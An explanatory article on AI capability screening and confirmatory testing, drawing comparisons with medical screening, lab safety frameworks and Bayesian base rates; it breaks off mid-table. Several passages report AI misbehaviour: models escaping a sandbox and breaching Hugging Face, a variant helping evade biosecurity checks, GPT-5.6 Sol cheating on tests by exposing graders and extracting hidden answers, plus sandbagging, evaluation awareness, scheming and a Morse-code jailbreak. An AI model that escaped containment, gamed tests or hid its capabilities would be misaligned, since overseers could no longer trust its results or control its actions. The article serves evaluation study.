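# Confirming the results of AI screening tests, and the risks of the follow-up tests

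## What are screening and confirmatory tests of an AI system?

Before releasing a new model, developers of artificial intelligence test it for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or skill at breaking into computers. Many of these tests are cheap and automatic. A program gives the model questions or tasks and marks the answers. Other tests need experts, laboratories or human volunteers, so developers and outside institutes tend to keep them for cases where the cheap tests have found something worrying or unclear. A *screening test* is a cheap, broad evaluation for finding which systems or behaviours need closer study. A *confirmatory test* is a deeper evaluation that establishes whether a screening result is true.

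In October 2026, OpenAI had a worrying screening result for GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. The result came from an automated test, a set of questions on biological risk that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. When scored on its most frequent answer over 32 attempts, the model got 78.3% right, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). But it refused 9.4% of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could answer correctly. OpenAI therefore calculated a second score, counting refusals as correct answers, and got 85.0%. The company's indicative threshold for "High" biological capability, one step below its top level, is 80%, which falls between the two scores.

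A developer with scores like these can still release the model to everybody, restrict it, or hold it back for more tests. OpenAI kept the model in the High category because the adjusted scores passed the High mark on three of four evaluations. It offers the model only to organisations that it approves, on the same conditions as the previous version. It also cautioned that its tests measure particular abilities and are not a full assessment of the model's ability to cause biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the company's own account of the testing, lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, including virology troubleshooting and the prediction of protein function. Scoring well on any of them is still some way short of being able to make a weapon.

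Deeper tests do not always settle whether a model is dangerous. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4 start with knowledge questions and go on to *uplift trials*, which compare what people achieve with and without an AI system's help, and to experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. After these tests, Anthropic still could not rule out the danger, and it released the model under stricter safeguards as "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

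### Positive and negative results

A test result is *positive* if it indicates danger and *negative* if it indicates no danger. A *false positive* indicates a danger that doesn't exist, and a *false negative* misses a real one. The *sensitivity* of a test is the share of dangerous systems that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe systems that it clears. The *base rate* is the probability of danger before anyone runs the test, and it strongly affects how likely a positive result is to be correct.

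The vocabulary comes from medicine, as does this example from Wilson and Jungner (1968). In *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a handbook for the World Health Organization, they imagined 100 people of whom 20 are anaemic, a base rate of 20%. A clinic measures the haemoglobin in their blood. If it flags everyone below 12 grams per 100 millilitres, it catches 19 of the 20 anaemic people and wrongly flags 10 of the 80 healthy ones, so the test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of about 88%. If the clinic uses the same blood test but lowers the cut-off to 10 grams, it wrongly flags only 2 healthy people but misses 5 anaemic ones, so sensitivity falls to 75% and specificity rises to about 98%.

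OpenAI's 80% line is a cut-off of this sort. Counting refusals as correct answers has the same effect as lowering the line. More models score above it, so the test misses fewer dangerous ones but raises more false alarms. That trade-off is sensible for a first test. Wilson and Jungner accepted a fairly high rate of false positives in screening but wanted very few false negatives, because a missed case can be disastrous for the patient and, if the disease is infectious, for others. They also repeated a warning from earlier American writers that large numbers of fruitless referrals harm the public and reduce its goodwill toward health agencies.

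Blood pressure and blood sugar, however, seem to vary continuously across a population, with no gap between the sick and the well. Wilson and Jungner pointed out that if "diseased" means "above this value", then in theory a test of that value has no false positives. Errors still occur because doctors usually measure something indirect. Their example was glaucoma, which doctors looked for by measuring pressure in the eye, until a survey found as many glaucoma patients with normal pressure as with raised pressure.

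Dangerous capability in AI seems to be a matter of degree, like blood pressure. Developers choose a threshold, then measure an indirect sign of the capability they fear. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates how much the sign can differ from the capability itself. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Both findings can be true because carrying out a protocol takes more than writing one. The laboratory result does not establish that the much stronger models of late 2026 would also have no significant effect.

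### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A *capability* test measures what a model can do, and a *propensity* test measures what it tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) called for developers to run both. It referred to propensity tests as "alignment evaluations" and listed behaviours they should cover, such as resisting shutdown and pursuing goals that no developer or user supplied. A model can be a concern in one respect but not the other. CSIS notes that an obedient model may help a malicious user do something terrible, and that a model may also break rules while trying to be helpful.

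In practice, propensity interferes with measuring capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model works) as OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, with no further training. Yet Astra scored 63.3% on the same biological questions, fifteen percentage points lower than GPT-Rosalind-6, and refused to answer 29.2% of them. Its lower score therefore does not show that it is less capable in biology. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". By that definition, a model's performance on a test can fall well short of its capability.

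*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools, computing time or further training to close that gap and bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation produces false negatives. Refusals are the obvious obstacle, and one way around them is *safeguards-off testing*, in which the developer removes refusals, filters or other protections so that testers can measure the underlying capability. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of the same OpenAI model with full protections, with the external biological filters off, and in an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards.

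Removing a layer of protection also exposed a fault that had been hidden in the complete product. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity checks, though every variant with full protections refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request even without the filters.

Scores are harder to interpret when testers cannot switch off a model's refusals. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio compared a new model with older ones on two sets of biology questions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but outscored the new model on those they answered. Their higher scores may reflect greater knowledge of biology, but the questions they answered may also have been easier.

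*Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave badly, to find faults that ordinary questions miss. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a fault discovered only after release. When a test lets a model take actions, such as running programs or attacking a practice network, testers put it in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to isolate it from everything outside. *Invasive testing* means any test that alters the model, removes its safeguards or lets it act on real systems or people.

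### The medical origin of the two stages

American public-health officials worked out the two-stage design around 1950. In 1951, a conference of the Commission on Chronic Illness defined screening as "the presumptive identification of unrecognized disease or defect" by tests that staff can apply quickly. Screening sorts people who probably have a disease from people who probably do not, and physicians then make the diagnosis. Wilson and Jungner adopted this definition and added ten criteria for a worthwhile programme. Among other things, the disease should be an important problem with a suitable test and an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis should be available, and there should be an agreed policy on whom to treat. The criteria are still named after them, although Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, traced eight similar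 ones to an American list from 1955.

The motive was partly economic, because quick tests by less trained staff save doctors' time. Specialists who can probe an AI model for weapons knowledge are also scarce. Wilson and Jungner thought screening and confirmatory tests differed in degree, with a screening test allowed a larger margin of error. The same holds for AI tests. A trial in which volunteers write protocols can confirm the result of a question set and also serve as the screen for a laboratory trial.

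They thought the possibility of treatment was perhaps the most important criterion, since telling people they have an untreatable condition may only harm them. They also noted that when nearly everyone in a population has parasitic worms, treating everyone can be cheaper than confirming a virtually certain diagnosis. Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 looks similar in that the company applied the remedy without a confirmed diagnosis, but it did so because it was unsure and preferred to err on the side of protection.

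Breast screening shows how the second stage can burden the person tested. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious comes back for more X-ray views and often an ultrasound. If doubt remains, a doctor takes a sample of breast tissue (a biopsy). *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), a paper on using AI to reduce the reading of mammograms, describes this sequence and cites Canadian figures for it. The figures come from *Cost-Effectiveness of Breast Cancer Screening Using Digital Mammography in Canada* (Wilkinson, Mainprize and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a cohort of Canadian women born in 1975 and assumed that every woman attended every appointment.

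| Per 1,000 women alive at 40, with screening every two years from 40 to 74 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Mammograms | about 16,100 |
| Recalls for further imaging | 1,484 |
| Biopsies | 190.8 |
| Biopsies that found no cancer | 126.4 |
| Cancers that screening detected | 64.4 |
| Deaths averted, compared with no screening | 11.9 |

Roughly one recall in 23 led to a cancer diagnosis, and two biopsies in three found no cancer. Further examination of women who turned out not to have cancer cost about 127,500 Canadian dollars, compared with 1.44 million for the screening itself. The unneeded biopsies also did harm beyond the money spent, and AI testing has a similar problem. *Test harm* is the expected damage from running a test, apart from its price and the time it takes.

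The order of the steps also matters. Only about one in eight recalls led to a biopsy, because more imaging had settled the rest. Likewise, an AI developer with a doubtful score can repeat the test with better prompts before anyone removes the safeguards.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, whereas a tumour looks the same on an X-ray whether or not the patient knows she is being X-rayed. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. The model might even underperform deliberately, which is called *sandbagging*. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues included the ability to tell testing from real use in their list of dangerous capabilities.

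There is now some direct evidence, though it is modest. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation. Some misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, in particular cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse, while other results hardly changed. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, but Anthropic also allowed that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises an attempt at misuse, in which case it would be just as careful in real use.

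Models also change in ways that patients do not. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models respond over time to a fixed set of 542 biology prompts. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. The difference between models and patients is partly one of degree, since blood pressure also varies from day to day. But a developer can alter a model's safeguards after testing, and the old result then no longer describes the current product.

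A biopsy can harm only the patient, but testing an AI system that can take actions may also harm people outside the test. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had neither developed the models nor taken part in the evaluation.

AI testers have one advantage over doctors, which is that they can copy the subject, remove the safeguards from the copy, ask it the same question a thousand times and delete it afterwards. But they have no definitive test to check their results against. After a biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue, and from many such diagnoses a screening programme learns how often its mammograms are wrong. Wilson and Jungner could fill in their table for anaemia only by assuming that all 100 people had been definitively examined.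 No one has done the equivalent for AI models and biological weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could yet measure the sensitivity or specificity of OpenAI's question set.

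## How do developers decide which results need deeper testing?

No developer can yet calculate how often its screening tests are wrong. Instead, the large developers have written policies, with names like "frontier safety framework" or "responsible scaling policy", that set out in advance what they will do when a result worries them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a British research institute on AI governance.

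Most of these documents define *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without stronger protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, describes the usual procedure, in which the developer tests a model and compares the results with the threshold. The comparison is difficult because it usually means judging whether a score meets a written description. OpenAI's High level in biology, for instance, depends on whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

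### OpenAI: automated scores, then deep dives

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI runs two kinds of test. *Scalable evaluations* are automatic and frequent. For each one, OpenAI chooses in advance a score, such as 80% for GPT-Rosalind-6, that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. *Deep dives* are slower inquiries, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, that check what the automatic tests found. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI uses both kinds because it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests it can repeat at the same pace.

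When a model scores above the line, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which judges whether deeper testing is needed. The group can conclude that the model has reached the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive to get more evidence. Top management can approve or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

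A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical, the top level, also needs them during development. Doubt about whether a model has reached Critical can therefore delay training and internal use as well as the launch.

This version of the framework dates from April 2025 and appears to be the latest OpenAI has published. In August 2026, after the July sandbox escape, the company announced that it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Meanwhile, it has added further checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before people outside the company get it. If OpenAI needs more time, it pauses training or holds the model back, as it did with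 GPT-6.1 Astra. The advisory group's part in these reviews looks optional, since the company writes only that the group "may" examine its decisions.

### Anthropic: from two assessments to one argument

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had two formal stages, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). In a *preliminary assessment*, staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met that description if automated tests in risky domains showed a gain worth at least four times the *effective compute*, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. If neither condition held, Anthropic didn't have to run further tests, though an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer could order them anyway.

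The fourfold figure measured how much a model had improved since the last full test. A large but harmless improvement would therefore trigger the second stage, while a small but dangerous one might not.

In the second stage, the *comprehensive assessment*, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to have reached a capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether they had done so. If they had not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

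On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its online log of changes to the policy that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets no score that moves a model from one stage to the next. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on periodic Risk Reports, in which it weighs capabilities, threats and protections together and argues that the remaining risk is justified. For some thresholds, it also wants outsiders to review the argument. In April 2026,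 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in Anthropic's governance, gained the power to request these reviews and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

One threshold in the new policy, for the automation of AI research, does contain numbers. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

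The arithmetic is exact, but it relies on an uncertain baseline. Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would be if AI contributed little to the research, which nobody can observe any more. It must also compare the current pace with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article on the episode, reports that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The estimate is too close to two, and its baseline too uncertain, to show whether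 Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing to the American securities regulator before its stock-market listing. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the threshold met, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". However, outsiders cannot check the expectation. In the filing, Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects, and METR says redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models.

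### Google DeepMind: warnings with a safety buffer

Google DeepMind's approach also relies on a forecast. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and it designs *early warning evaluations* to go off before a model reaches one, leaving a *safety buffer* between the warning and the threshold. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It wanted the buffer to be wide enough that a model would not reach a threshold between one round of tests and the next.

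Anthropic's first policy worked on the same principle, with a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and a sixfold buffer. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of *T*. It should trigger the warning at *T*/6. If a model with effective compute *C* does not trigger it, *C* is below *T*/6, so at the next test, at 4*C*, the model is still below two-thirds of *T*. If the buffer were smaller than the interval between tests, a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next.

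It is hard to know where *T*/6 lies. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought this carried minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need proper quantitative predictions later. Buffers measured in compute also don't account for improvements from other sources, such as better tools around a finished model, which is presumably why both companies added a time limit.

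Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) sets an *alert threshold* for each set of early warning evaluations. A result above the threshold means that the model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Because such a result is a prediction about the near future, it is not a false alarm just because later testing finds the model still below the critical level.

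Under the first version, Google responded to an alert with a plan based on the results and on how it meant to deploy the model. Since September 2025 the company has also described a "holistic" assessment that follows the early warnings. This includes a comprehensive analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Some protections apply before a model reaches a critical level, so a model has some safeguards while it is being studied.

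Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* was published on 17 April 2026 and was still the latest version in late July. It added a section on governance and, in certain domains, Tracked Capability Levels alongside the critical levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the newsletter Frontier Risk, considers it an improvement overall but finds the governance section thin, since Google still judges its own results with little outside accountability.

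### The EU Code: a full assessment whatever the first result

In the European Union, developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must complete a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, even if lighter tests found no problems. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes this requirement in a guide to the Code. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and this chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers run the lighter tests at points they choose during a model's life, based for example on date, computing power or stage of development.

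Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule the risk out. A less advanced test can therefore end the inquiry only with a very strong negative result, whereas in medical screening an ordinary negative is enough to end testing.

Developers still judge the outcome themselves, but they must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities beforehand and decide which tiers they will accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the timing critical because it stops developers from adjusting their tolerance when a release is at stake. Developers must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. They are not supposed to release the model while any systemic risk remains above the acceptable level.

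Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules underlying the Code of Practice, with powers that include requests for information, access to models and recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). None of the companies' own frameworks gives an outside body comparable powers. OpenAI nonetheless treats its framework as the foundation. In May 2026 it published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

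| Framework | What is a number | What is judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A warning score on each automated test | Whether to order a deep dive, and whether the model has reached the level |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (until February 2026) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Whether staff have shown that the model is below the threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | For AI research only: a doubled rate of progress, or replacement of staff within five times the cost | The baseline, the share due to automation, and every other threshold |
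| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold on early warning evaluations | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| EU Code | Trigger points and measurable risk tiers, both of the developer's choosing | Which tiers are acceptable, and whether a cheap test is conclusive |

### Acting as if the danger were confirmed

If a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may treat the model as though it has and apply the safeguards for that threshold. This is called a *precautionary designation*. Anthropic's old policy required this after a failed assessment, and the company used the same reasoning for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI has since made precautionary designations for three prominent models.

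The first was ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology when it launched the system in July 2025. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had activated the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

In February 2026 OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the company's first launch at High in that field. Again, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. In both cases, the designation allowed OpenAI to launch the model under stronger protections without settling whether it reached High.

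Switching on High-level safeguards without waiting for a deep test is often reasonable. The test may take months and still be inconclusive, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The main drawbacks of the safeguards are their cost and the legitimate requests they block, but a company that expects to need them soon loses little by switching them on early.

This trade-off is harder to accept at the Critical level, where safeguards must cover development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the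 new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the change to more evidence and additional evaluations since the earlier assessment. The company now believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is close to the framework's definition of Critical. The precaution thus came before the confirmation, and the training run had resumed before OpenAI announced the result.

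Anthropic's November declaration on AI research resembles these designations, but Anthropic was judging where its research was heading, while OpenAI was unsure what an existing model could do. Anthropic had a good reason not to wait. Much of the evidence consists of what its filing calls "lagging indicators", since a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic had also disclosed on 2 November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

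At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was meant to give Anthropic time to meet a higher standard, and that no safety incident or credible fear of one had prompted it.

If a developer gives every new model a precautionary designation because it can't rule out danger, the designation becomes less and less informative about any particular model. Similarly, a clinic that treats everyone it can't clear never learns how many of its patients were ill. The developer may also face the same uncertainty at the next threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, once the company treated a model as having crossed one threshold, it had to assess the model further to show that it did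 not require the next level of protection, where the safeguards are more expensive and a mistake matters more.

### Are the triggers too vague, or too easy to change?

Some critics of the frameworks think the rules leave so much to judgement that they hardly bind anyone. Others accept that the rules were once binding but object that developers rewrite them when a model comes close to triggering them.

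The newsletter writer Zvi discusses the policy's vagueness in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He considers flexibility its "fundamental design principle" and writes that its exact wording merits less attention than he would normally give a new policy. METR raised a more specific objection when it reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report, of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim could still be right. The review had some effect, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report and issued an updated review that anticipated the changes.

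Some dangers have no trigger for deeper testing. OpenAI's framework lists "research categories", such as sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which the company studies without holding models to a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, supports the list but raises the concern that a model could undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice, and that OpenAI has no real plan for this. A model that undermined safeguards could also spoil the screening tests that the other triggers depend on.

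Most of the evidence on rewriting comes from when the changes were made. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that OpenAI replaced the first version of its framework just before it released its model o3. OpenAI started on a third version as Astra approached the Critical level. Anthropic replaced its policy two weeks after admitting how hard it had become to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds. It then revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to that threshold and to the one for AI research.

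The change to the AI research threshold could affect the answer. In February, the baseline was AI progress between 2018 and 2024. By July, it also included the fastest progress that Anthropic had sustained without significant help from AI. The company was fairly confident that its faster progress in 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI. If so, the new wording raises the baseline and makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, which counts against the suspicion that it meant to avoid crossing it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi observes that the new definitions are more detailed than the old ones, which ought to make a later reinterpretation easier to spot.

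Crossing the threshold also requires less of Anthropic than it did under the old policy, and this is the more serious criticism. Under version 2.2, the company had committed to bringing the risks of its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode counts the abandonment of its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop among the company's retreats. Zvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

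Anthropic argues that a developer acting alone cannot keep the overall risk low, because if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It has kept some commitments that apply if competitors do the same, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Amodei also replied to Calvin directly. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed costly steps the company had taken, including very aggressive filtering of biological requests and a delay to its Mythos model. GovAI gives the new policy a qualified defence, arguing that an honest account of a company's constraints is better than commitments it won't keep.

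That defence is persuasive about honesty, but it doesn't answer the critics' practical point that saying a company may pause is a weaker promise than saying it must. OpenAI responds to such doubts mainly by pointing to its conduct. In its November statement, it said it had paused training and held back models, and accepted that its new requirements slow its releases. These are real sacrifices, though OpenAI decided on each of them itself. Amodei now wants legislation under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and regulators could block their release and even their training.

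## What does a single screening result tell us?

The frameworks set out what a company will do after a worrying result, but worrying results are often wrong. Even with a good test, most worrying results are false alarms when the danger is rare.

Suppose testers screen 10,000 AI systems, of which 200 are dangerous, a base rate of 2%. Their test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 180 of the 200 dangerous systems, but also 490 of the 9,800 safe ones. Only 180 of the 670 flagged systems, or about 27%, are dangerous. The test clears 9,330 systems, including 20 dangerous ones, so a system with a negative result has about a 0.2% probability of being dangerous.

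These numbers are only illustrative. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then:

P(danger, given a positive) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

P(danger, given a negative) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*)

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A dangerous system is 18 times as likely as a safe one to test positive (90% against 5%), and this ratio is called the *Bayes factor*. Before the test, the odds of danger are 1 to 49. A positive result multiplies them by 18, which gives 18 to 49, again a 27% probability of danger. The same test gives very different probabilities at other base rates.

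| Base rate | Probability of danger after a positive | Probability of danger after a negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

With this test, a system that tests positive is more likely to be dangerous than safe only if the base rate is above about 5%. At a base rate of 50%, a system that passes still has almost a one in ten chance of being dangerous.

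As with the haemoglobin test, the sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off. *If you're presenting a classifier that detects misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a good detector of bad behaviour can perform badly if its developers set the cut-off using unrealistic data.

A reassuring result also has to be strong evidence to lower the estimated risk much. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research applies this arithmetic to *scheming*, in which a model intentionally works against its developer's safety measures, in *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is a schemer, and wants a procedure that blocks 95% of schemers and wrongly blocks 10% of other models. A pass would then have a Bayes factor of 18 in the model's favour and lower the probability of scheming to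 a little over 1%. Redwood thinks that searching for bad behaviour might provide a factor of 2, which would lower the probability only to 11%, and that reaching 10 would be very hard.

### Why the base rate is hard to estimate

A doctor can look up how common anaemia is among patients like hers, but a new AI model has no comparable population, so testers usually start from what they know about its predecessors. Before evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had concluded that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to bring serious risks from automated AI research or from models replicating on their own. It then estimated the new model's *50% time horizon* at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model was expected to complete half of the tasks that take people that long. This was in line with the trend from earlier models, and METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental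 improvement.

This method depends on the trend continuing. In November 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the time horizon of frontier models on cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). METR found that by October 2026 models at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). An estimate based on the earlier pace would therefore be too low. METR's November update on public models also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant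 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

The record of past disasters is not much help either. If 50 frontier models had caused no catastrophe, that record would still be compatible with a base rate of almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. One careful person could therefore put the base rate at 0.5% and another at 10%. Given the same positive result, the first would estimate an 8% probability of danger and the second 67%.

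### What makes a harmless system look dangerous

Programs score most screening tests, and one programming mistake can produce hundreds of false alarms. *scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes tests of whether models behave worse when they believe nobody is evaluating them. OpenAI's model o1 seemed to, by a wide margin. But some of the test scenarios began with an empty file that the model was supposed to fill in later. On the model's first turn, before it had done anything, the scoring program found the required items missing from the file and recorded a secret violation. One violation was enough to fail a whole run. Of the 712 runs affected, 676 were false positives, and o1's apparent scheming disappeared once the researchers corrected the scores.

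The same project also had an error in the other direction. A grader checked for secret sabotage in a scenario where somebody was about to deploy a harmful AI agent, and found it in 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs. The researchers took this to mean that the model barely reacted. A second grader, which they had checked against 35 hand-labelled transcripts, showed that the model had responded in all 60 runs, usually by objecting openly in its report. The first grader had counted secret actions correctly, but the researchers had used its count to judge whether the model reacted at all. They found both errors by reading transcripts.

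A model can also get a high score by cheating. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In some submissions, the model hid code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

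| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
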